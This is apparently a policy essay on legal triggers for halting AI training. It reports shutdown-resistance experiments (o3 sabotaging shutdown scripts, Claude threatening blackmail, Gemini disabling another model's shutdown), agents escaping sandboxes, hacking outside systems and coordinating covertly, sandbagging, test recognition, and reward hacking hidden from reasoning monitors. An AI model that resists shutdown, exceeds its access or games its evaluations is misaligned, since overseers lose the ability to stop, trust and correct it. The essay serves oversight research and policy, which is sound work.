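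Conflicting instructions are more common. Suppose an agent is told to solve ten problems, and after the fifth it sees a notice that its computer is about to shut down. If it saves its answers first, it delays the shutdown by a few seconds. The word "delays" covers this, but few people would want to halt training over it. A statute could allow a short grace period and count only interference with the stop mechanism or work that continues after the period ends. It could also require developers to train models to put an authorised stop above every task, so that a company couldn't blame resistance on a vague prompt.

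Many server programs run under a supervisor program that restarts them after a crash. An agent restarted this way hasn't resisted shutdown unless it set up the restart itself. If it didn't, the operator still can't stop it, but the fault lies with the company, and an activity trigger for running a model without a working way to stop it would fit better.

A model that argues against being stopped but then stops hasn't resisted shutdown. Penalising the argument would encourage developers to train models to keep quiet, and people would lose a useful warning. A threat is resistance even if the model would have complied in the end, because it is an attempt to prevent the shutdown. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment with fictional emails in which Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown.

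The definition doesn't cover a model that copies itself to another computer when nobody is trying to stop it, even though a copy the operator doesn't know about could make every later shutdown attempt fail. Soares and colleagues' condition about preserving people's ability to stop the system covers this case, but a law would need a separate clause for it.

Another gap in the definition is that "it" refers only to the system itself. In a 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a different model that it had worked well with in the past, although nobody was trying to stop Gemini. The definition should therefore cover attempts to stop "it or another AI system".

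### Why a system might resist

The usual theoretical argument is that a system can't achieve much once it is off, so systems with very different goals all have a reason to stay on. Philosophers describe staying on as an instrumentally convergent goal. The argument doesn't depend on the system fearing death or wanting to live.

Thornley proved a version of this from six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and plans. Under those assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably act to keep it unpressed. If it prefers the outcome after the button is pressed, it will press the button itself. For example, an agent that prefers solving ten problems to solving five would block a shutdown after the fifth.

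Thorstad thinks these arguments need much more support before they show that dangerous systems would be hard to shut down. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and most goals would suffer in a catastrophe. Thornley also assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. But a preference can depend on a request. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. Developers might be able to train models to have similar preferences, though they would need experiments to find out whether they had succeeded.

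### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research published detailed results in July 2025 in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Palisade gave each model simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down. The model could alter the program that would carry out the shutdown, and Palisade recorded how often it did.

In Palisade's initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three of them, all OpenAI reasoning models, still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

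Some readers objected that the models had conflicting orders, since they couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. Resistance fell when Palisade made the wording clearer, but codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even with the task unfinished. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, made sabotage more frequent. OpenAI intended the opposite, since it trains its models to give those rules priority over a user's requests.

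Palisade also tested for something like a survival drive. When it told models that they would never run again after the shutdown, all of them resisted more often. Palisade cautioned that the models probably recognized this as fiction. A reader rewrote the prompt as a scored exercise in which the model earned points for letting the shutdown happen, and found that adding the "never run again" warning made no appreciable difference. The reader concluded that the models tended to finish whatever task they thought someone was grading.

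The models of July 2025 had a high tendency to resist shutdown, at least in this test. But Palisade didn't think they were a significant threat, because they couldn't yet carry out long plans.

### The reply from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version of the test. When the model had no advance warning of a shutdown, it complied immediately in only 7% of runs. This figure is not directly comparable with Palisade's result for o3, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including saving work or submitting answers early, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

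When the researchers told Gemini beforehand that it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. It reached 100% when they also said that this took priority over everything else and explained how to comply. It stayed at 100% when they told Gemini that a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs. All three models also complied every time when the order came after they had finished the problems.

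Google DeepMind concluded that unclear priorities had caused the behaviour. It described the danger as accidental harm, which neither the user nor the model intends, and found little evidence that models were pursuing aims of their own. Gemini's written reasoning supports this, since in a third of the failures without a warning the model considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

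A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that the model does work out that a shutdown would get in its way, but that for now an explicit instruction outweighs this reasoning. On this view, developers can't write an explicit instruction for every such case, and the reasoning may get stronger as they train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that a tendency to finish the current task explained all the results, so there was no need to assume a general tendency to keep running. The disagreement was partly about future models, and no experiment has shown whether the first tendency develops into the second.

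The reply is persuasive about motive, but an operator who needs to stop a runaway agent may not have written perfect instructions beforehand. Whether the switch failed matters more for a legal trigger than why it failed.

### Palisade's answer and newer models

Palisade accepted that clearer prompts helped but said ambiguity in the prompts "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. In a later study of thirteen models, which Thorstad summarises, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

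Live Science reports instead that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97% with stricter prompts. Perhaps the two accounts describe different wording, or the same wording in a different part of the prompt. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and found them less effective than the prompts DeepMind had written. A legal test would have to specify the exact prompt and where it goes, since both can greatly change the result.

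Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer too much from the thirteen-model study. The models weren't doing anything harmful, it was one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind had eliminated the behaviour with clearer instructions. These are good reasons to doubt that the study predicts a catastrophe. But a lawmaker doesn't need such a prediction, because a trigger only has to identify models whose stop controls might fail.

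Palisade Research moved beyond maths problems in February 2026, when it demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz study's results are harder to explain by ambiguity. Dawn Song, one of its authors, told Fortune that its prompts had no language stressing the importance of the task. According to a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be copying human loyalty from their training data, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

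Anthropic has measured a related tendency in newer models. It gave them coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were working in. The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. However, none of these runs included an order to stop, and a model that stays inside its sandbox might still interfere with a shutdown.

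### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 began with a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving one another messages in a shared software store in May. In early July, their activity crashed the store. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. However, the people leading the response didn't know that the agents had been using the store to communicate. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

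METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored. They already had answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got them.

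Some of this resembles shutdown resistance. Agents found new routes after OpenAI closed old ones, although OpenAI was closing a security hole and had not ordered any agent to stop. One agent passed its notes to a successor with a larger computing budget. Others left behind small programs that reported to the board after the agents' own runs had ended, but the programs were there to collect information about scoring. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs in experiments that helped the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

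OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after a security alert, and its account includes no case of an agent resisting. The incident was an escape from a test environment in reckless pursuit of a task. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* likewise describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended.

A trigger that required resistance to a stop order would not have fired. Nobody gave such an order for eleven days after the new board appeared, because nobody in charge knew there was anything to stop. A trigger based on the ability to resist shutdown might have fired, because by 19 July the agents had administrator control of a cluster that supported the virtual machines in OpenAI's research. Software with that much control could plausibly interfere with a shutdown.

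OpenAI had disclosed a separate case the day before it announced its part in the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI was able to pause it.

### The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later added a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

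- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
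- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic attributes the four incidents it studied in depth to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real. It found no attempt to evade oversight in any of them, and the models didn't break out of anything, since the connection was already open. The Opus 4.6 case is almost the reverse of shutdown resistance. A law that requires a way for people to stop a model should perhaps also require a way for the model to abandon a task. OpenAI came to a similar view about its own agents, which rarely abandoned impossible tasks.

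The behavior closest to resistance appeared when Anthropic later replayed parts of the incidents with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Once the filter had blocked its attack on the real target, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking it, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, which the filter also blocked. A statute would have to specify whether blocking one action is "an attempt to stop" the model, and therefore whether Mythos 5's further attempts count as resistance.

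In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In May, during a test that the security company Irregular ran, Google's Gemini guessed its way into three websites that it treated as part of the exercise, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, blames the test's setup and adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. As described, neither incident involved an order to stop.

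The table applies three possible wordings to these cases. "Arguable" means the model showed relevant skills but nobody tested them against a stop control.

| Incident | What it was | "Able to defeat a stop" | "Has resisted a stop" | "Has entered outside systems without permission" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Escape and reckless pursuit | Probably, by 19 July | No | Yes |
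| OpenAI model that posted to GitHub | Escape | Arguable | No | Depends whether posting counts as entry |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reckless pursuit | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reckless pursuit of the wrong target | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's internal model | Reckless pursuit, then stopped itself | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Reckless pursuit after failing to abort | Arguable | No | Yes |
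| Google's Gemini | Mistake about the limits of the test | No sign of it | No | Yes |
| Meta's model | Intrusion during a test | No sign of it | No | Yes |

The narrow incident wording misses every case. The wide wording catches nearly all of them, but it would trigger pauses constantly, as would anything broader. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If each one halted training, the pause would hardly ever end. Judging by the headline, METR wants independent investigations of the worst cases, which is a more proportionate response to a condition so easy to meet.

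### What a clean test proves

A tendency trigger depends on a rate, and low rates are hard to measure. Google DeepMind saw no resistance in 1,000 runs with its clearest instructions. If the true rate of resistance is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

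A model that never resists shutdown in 1,000 test runs could still resist about 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million attempts to stop it. The OpenAI models had 500 runs without resistance, so their rate could be twice as high. To show that a rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without resistance.

Short tests also tend to miss rare behaviour. If a model resists shutdown once in every 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of catching it. Even a single case of resistance in 1,000 runs leaves the true rate uncertain, since it is consistent with anything from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

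All this assumes that real use resembles the test, and that assumption is often the bigger problem. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If a company measured a rate of 0.3% in that setting, the rate in an internal test without those instructions and software might be 30%.

The formula also assumes that runs don't affect one another. METR looked at 533 agents active on the message board as the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Testing agents in isolation, even in a thousand runs, can't show how a thousand of them will behave when they can communicate.

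Regulators would also have to decide which runs to count. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one in 23,500. It later scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and ended up with seven runs, or one in 69 million. The rate was lower because the second search included a huge number of transcripts in which such an incident wasn't likely to happen, not because the models had become safer. For shutdown resistance, regulators should count only runs in which somebody tried to stop the model.

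### How much resistance a law could accept

A law can't demand a rate of zero, because no test could ever confirm it. Lawmakers could instead decide how many failures they would accept and work backwards:

expected failures = runs × share of runs that people try to stop × rate of resistance

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and people try to stop one in every thousand, which makes 10,000 attempts a day. If 0.3% of those attempts failed, there would be 30 failures a day. To keep failures to one a year, the failure rate could be no more than 1 in 3.65 million, and showing that would take about 11 million test runs without a failure.

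Testers could perhaps run 11 million short maths exercises. Realistic tests would be harder to run in such numbers, because each run in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Eleven million ten-hour runs would take more than 12,000 years of computer time, though many copies could work at once.

The acceptable rate of resistance also depends on whether there is a backup when the first shutdown attempt fails. If a model resists one attempt in 1,000 and a separate power cut-off fails one time in 1,000, both will fail together once in a million attempts, provided the two failures are unrelated. That would be a poor assumption for an agent with administrator control of the machines it runs on, because it might be able to interfere with both the shutdown command and the power cut-off.

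A workable standard for a model that can reach its own stop controls might be that it resists shutdown in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, with 95% confidence, under ordinary instructions that don't mention shutdown. Showing this would take 30,000 runs without resistance, or about 47,000 if the model resisted once. The threshold is a judgement, but large companies could afford the testing, and a rate that low would rule out anything like the behaviour Palisade found. If a model's escape could be irreversible, the company should also have to show that the model can't defeat the controls at all.

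### Which of the three should set off a pause

An incident is the easiest of the three to prove, and courts are used to deciding whether something happened. But it shouldn't be the only condition for a pause, because it may come too late, and resistance can't happen until someone tries to stop the model. An incident should halt the model involved and any training based on it until investigators know the cause.

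Tendency is the closest of the three to what people care about, which is whether a model will stop when told to. It is also the least stable. Changing a few sentences raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance from 7% to 100%. Measuring tendency can help a regulator decide how urgently to act. A high tendency to resist shutdown under ordinary instructions is a good reason to halt a model's training, but a low one does little to justify continuing.

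The main trigger should therefore be the ability to resist shutdown, because a model that can't defeat its stop controls can't resist shutdown, whatever its instructions or motives. Testers can ask the model to try, instead of waiting for rare behaviour to appear by chance. One objection is that every frontier model will soon have this ability as programming and hacking skills improve, which would make the pause permanent.

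Whether a model can resist shutdown depends on the controls it faces. The law could therefore require a company to stop further training whenever a model, with serious help from testers, can defeat the controls the company relies on. Training could resume once the company had built controls that the model can't defeat, such as a power cut-off on a separate network that no AI system can reach. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to the shared software store on 26 June, more than three weeks before anyone began stopping the runs. Such a test in June would have had a fair chance of showing that the controls weren't good enough.

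## How a trigger can miss, misfire or be gamed

A test in June could have caught OpenAI's agents only if someone had run it on the right systems and the agents had shown what they could do. Every trigger that relies on testing has this weakness, whether it concerns automated research or resistance to shutdown. Lawmakers also have to account for false alarms and for companies that would rather not set off the trigger.

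### Tests that understate what a model can do

A capability trigger goes off late if testers fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, and the shortfall can be large, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Companies struggle with elicitation even on their own models. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic tested its models' sabotage abilities but warned that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of them.

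Outside testers need at least what the company's own engineers have, including the same tools, a similar budget for chips, and permission to give the model extra training on the task. If a few days of extra training raise a score sharply, the model was probably close to having the ability already. A statute could require the company to disclose its own highest score on each test. An inspector who got a much lower score would know something was wrong with the inspection.

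Low scores can also be deliberate. A developer can sandbag by giving inspectors a version of the model with less time to think. A model might also underperform on its own if it infers that a high score would lead to restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using another AI to check GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though it found many instances of cheating in the same review. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the results. Such a checklist depends on the company's honesty, so a law that uses one should make false answers an offence.

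Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is doing. Cheng pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling what its reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this skill didn't exist yet.

Models can also recognise many tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

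Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models acted covertly, for example by hiding information, less often when they believed they were in a test. In the same study, extra training cut how often OpenAI's o3 acted covertly from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Models that recognize tests are a bigger problem for triggers based on tendency than for those based on ability. Testers can tell a model to do its best, and train it to, but they can't make it behave as though nobody were watching. The best remedy is probably to build tests from records of a company's ordinary work and insert some into that work unannounced. Inspectors could then compare the results with the model's behavior in logs of internal use. If it behaves much better in the tests, they should rely on the logs.

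### Testing during training

Developers often test a model when it is nearly finished. xAI (2025), for example, ran all its safety tests of Grok 4 Fast on a "near-final release checkpoint". Tests at that stage can inform the decision to release a model, but almost no training is left to pause. METR's *Updates* argued in January 2025 that testing before release isn't an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

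The alternative is to test saved copies during training. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required tests whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and further training. To leave a safety margin, the tests were meant to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the dangerous level.

The margin between the alarm threshold and the dangerous level has to be larger than the growth between tests. A model that scores just below the threshold, at slightly under a sixth of the dangerous level, could reach two-thirds of that level by the next test. The alarm would then go off when the model is a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, and that remaining margin has to cover slow testing and weak elicitation.

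Checkpoint testing takes a lot of time, partly because testers may have to post-train a copy of the unfinished model first. If a company stopped a 90-day run six times for five days each, training would take a third longer. The company could instead let the run continue while testers worked on the copy, but if the results took two weeks, the model would go through another 16% of its training before they arrived. A reasonable compromise is to run quick automatic tests at every checkpoint and stop the run only when a score jumps.

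A wide margin also stops more models that are harmless, unless the early warning has a mild consequence. Google's early-warning threshold works this way. The Decoder reports that Google's Deep Think model may have reached it for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google took precautions while it was still evaluating the risk. A law could require extra safeguards at the early warning and a halt only at the limit itself.

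Passing one test shouldn't clear a model permanently, since a company can later give it better tools and researchers can invent better tests. Regulators would need the power to retest a model for as long as the company uses it. They should also check that the company's own alarms and safeguards still work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

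### Models that outsiders never see

Better tests don't help if nobody outside the company knows that a model exists. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

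Internal use matters most for both triggers, because a company's own agents do its research and have access to its controls. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected later agents to do better. The study covered newly trained models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which omits the "plausibly" from METR's conclusion.

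Outside evaluators gained much better access that autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

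The earlier terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study the inner workings and behaviour of AI models.

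| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment section, on older terms | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact them |
| METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data, and interviews | Redact them, but METR can say so |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
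| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's team | More than it can with METR, since their rights to publish are more limited |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

A redaction does less harm if readers know about it. In its November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so the public can at least see where the gaps are. A company has a fair reason to hide training secrets from competitors, but much less reason to hide them from an official bound by secrecy. The law could therefore allow redactions only in the public version.

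Late assessments would matter more if a pause depended on their findings. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every three months, then by the time an assessment appears three months late, the company is using systems that can complete tasks twice as long as the assessed systems could.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR does not provide a real check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

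Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its least welcome finding, that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold months earlier. The finding is some evidence that METR is independent, and small outside teams do find things that companies miss. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. But Gyges is right about authority, because a company that can end an inspection at any time may do so just when the inspection becomes important.

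A statute could fix this by giving inspectors a legal right of entry and applying the trigger from a model's first internal use. Companies would also have to tell the regulator that the model exists. A compute threshold is good enough for deciding which models they must report, since crossing it would lead only to a notification.

### Avoiding the trigger on purpose

Hernández expects companies' in-house lawyers to look for grey areas in any ban and advise on how to get around it. A company could, for example, have one model propose experiments, a second write the code and a third interpret the results, so that perhaps none of them could do a researcher's job alone. It might also give one agent the ability to restart others, then test each of them separately for shutdown resistance. Inspectors should therefore test systems that work together as a group.

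A nominal human approver could defeat a rule about who directs the research, unless inspectors also check whether that person understands what they approve.

A company could also avoid running the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google had promised to publish such information at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release. Fortune later reported that OpenAI was not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". That was a reasonable claim, since OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but a company that can exempt a model by choosing its category will probably do so more often when a test could halt its training. A statute could treat a missing or late test as a failed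 one.

The hardest method to detect is training away the sign that inspectors look for. Google did this by accident in a small training run that wasn't part of any product, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. The run penalised reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly), but the penalty also affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

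If the 26% rise reflects real shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. An inspector who counted mentions would have reported an improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable Google run without the penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

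This one small run shows that a company can hide a warning sign without meaning to, but not how strong the effect would be in a frontier model. A developer that penalised its models for writing about avoiding shutdown might only teach them not to write about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

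A law could forbid such penalties and require companies to keep records of what their training rewarded. It shouldn't forbid training against the dangerous behaviour itself, which everyone wants developers to do. Inspectors need a second measure that the company has never used in training to tell whether the behaviour has gone or only the sign of it.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

Suppose companies around the world train 40 frontier models a year and 2 of them are truly over the line. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average it would then produce:

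true alarms = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
false alarms = 38 × 0.05 = 1.9

About half the alarms would be false, even though the test is much better than any that exists for these two capabilities. The test would also miss a dangerous model about once every five years.

A second test would help, but the result depends on how the law combines the two. The figures below assume that the second test is as accurate as the first and that their errors are unrelated.

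| Rule | Dangerous models halted | Harmless models halted | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 of 2 | 1.9 of 38 | 49% |
| Halt if either of two tests flags the model | 1.98 of 2 | 3.7 of 38 | 35% |
| Halt only if both tests flag it | 1.62 of 2 | 0.1 of 38 | 94% |
| One test, in a later year when 20 of the 40 are dangerous | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 95% |

The last row uses the same test as the first, and its alarms are more reliable only because dangerous models have become common. A trigger will therefore seem least reliable when it first goes off, which is also when a pause could do the most good. Companies will be able to argue that alarms from those early years were false, and they will be right about many of them.

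Repeated testing makes false alarms more common. If a regulator tested ten checkpoints of every model and each test had a separate 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of harmless models would set one off at some point. That is about 15 models a year, compared with 2 if each model were tested once. The regulator should therefore respond to an alarm by running a second test on that checkpoint. If it halted training only when both tests raised an alarm, it would halt training on about one harmless model a year.

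A developer can also cheat by repeating a test and submitting only the best result. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs. The law should require companies to register each test before running it and to report every result.

### Who has to prove it

When a single alarm is about as likely to be false as true, the side with the burden of proof will often lose. The right rule depends on how bad the two mistakes are. Let C be the cost of halting a harmless model, H the cost of missing a dangerous one, and p the chance that the model is over the line. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × H. Halting is therefore better when:

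p > C / (C + H)

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as halting a harmless one, officials should halt training whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the example above, a model that passes its only test has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous and can continue training. One that fails has a 49% chance and should be halted. If a model fails the first test and passes the second, the chance is still 9%, so training should stay halted until the model passes a third test, which would lower the chance to about 1%. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt would let training continue in all of these cases.

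The factor of 20 is invented, and people who think these risks are exaggerated would choose a lower one. But the burden should fall on the developer unless the two mistakes are about equally bad. The developer also has the records and understands the model best.

The Beijing scientists put the burden on developers, and ControlAI's draft British bill partly does. For the offence of recklessness, the bill presumes a substantial risk when someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. A developer who has also ignored required precautions in a way connected with the risk is presumed reckless unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption of risk doesn't mention automated research, so prosecutors would have to prove that such research created a substantial risk.

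Reversing the burden has a serious drawback, because no number of tests can prove that a model will never resist shutdown. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. If the law said only that developers must prove safety, one regulator might accept a confidently written argument while another might accept nothing. The law, or regulations under it, should therefore list the evidence that would be enough.

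The burden of proof could also shift in stages. Officials might need only reasonable grounds, such as one failed or missing test, to halt training for 60 days. The developer would then have to produce the listed evidence. If it couldn't, the halt would continue, and the regulator would have to justify each renewal in public.

Companies need a way to appeal, since some halts will be mistaken. But if an appeal suspended the halt, a 90-day training run could finish before the court ruled. The AI Kill Switch Act already requires companies to comply while they appeal. In return, they should get a quick decision. The quickest way to settle a disputed test result would be to have a different team run a new test. Judges could then concentrate on whether officials had followed the law. Governments could also compensate companies for idle chips when a halt proves mistaken, which would make officials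 more careful and companies less hostile.

### Pressure to move the line

A company may see a threshold differently once a valuable model has crossed it. Anthropic dropped its entry-level threshold when it could no longer easily show that its models were below it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. He still wants companies to honour their thresholds when they think a case shouldn't count.

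Politicians would face the same pressure from companies, investors and their own economic advisers. The critics will sometimes be right, because lawmakers set the threshold years earlier with much less information. The law has to allow corrections without letting a company negotiate over the model it has just finished. It could let officials tighten the threshold immediately, but any loosening would apply only to models whose training starts at least six months later.

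Published reasons would help too. The British draft would require the Secretary of State to give Parliament evidence that the precautions for dangerous skills are adequate and go no further than necessary, and to review this assessment at least every six months. The reviews should keep the rules up to date, though they would also give companies a regular opportunity to argue for weaker ones.

### Comparing the remedies

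Using several indicators is the best protection against a single bad test, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that deliberately underperforms could lower its score on every capability test, but it would be much harder for it to also change the company's approval records and chip use. If companies used the same indicators, they could also be compared fairly. In October, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and reported that people were still involved. A month later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The two companies may differ that much, or they may have measured different things.

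A presumption of danger is the cheapest remedy for the state and the best answer to skipped tests. It discourages companies from hiding information, because a company that won't show its evidence can't get the halt lifted. Its main drawback is that more harmless models will stay halted for longer. It also does nothing about models the regulator doesn't know about.

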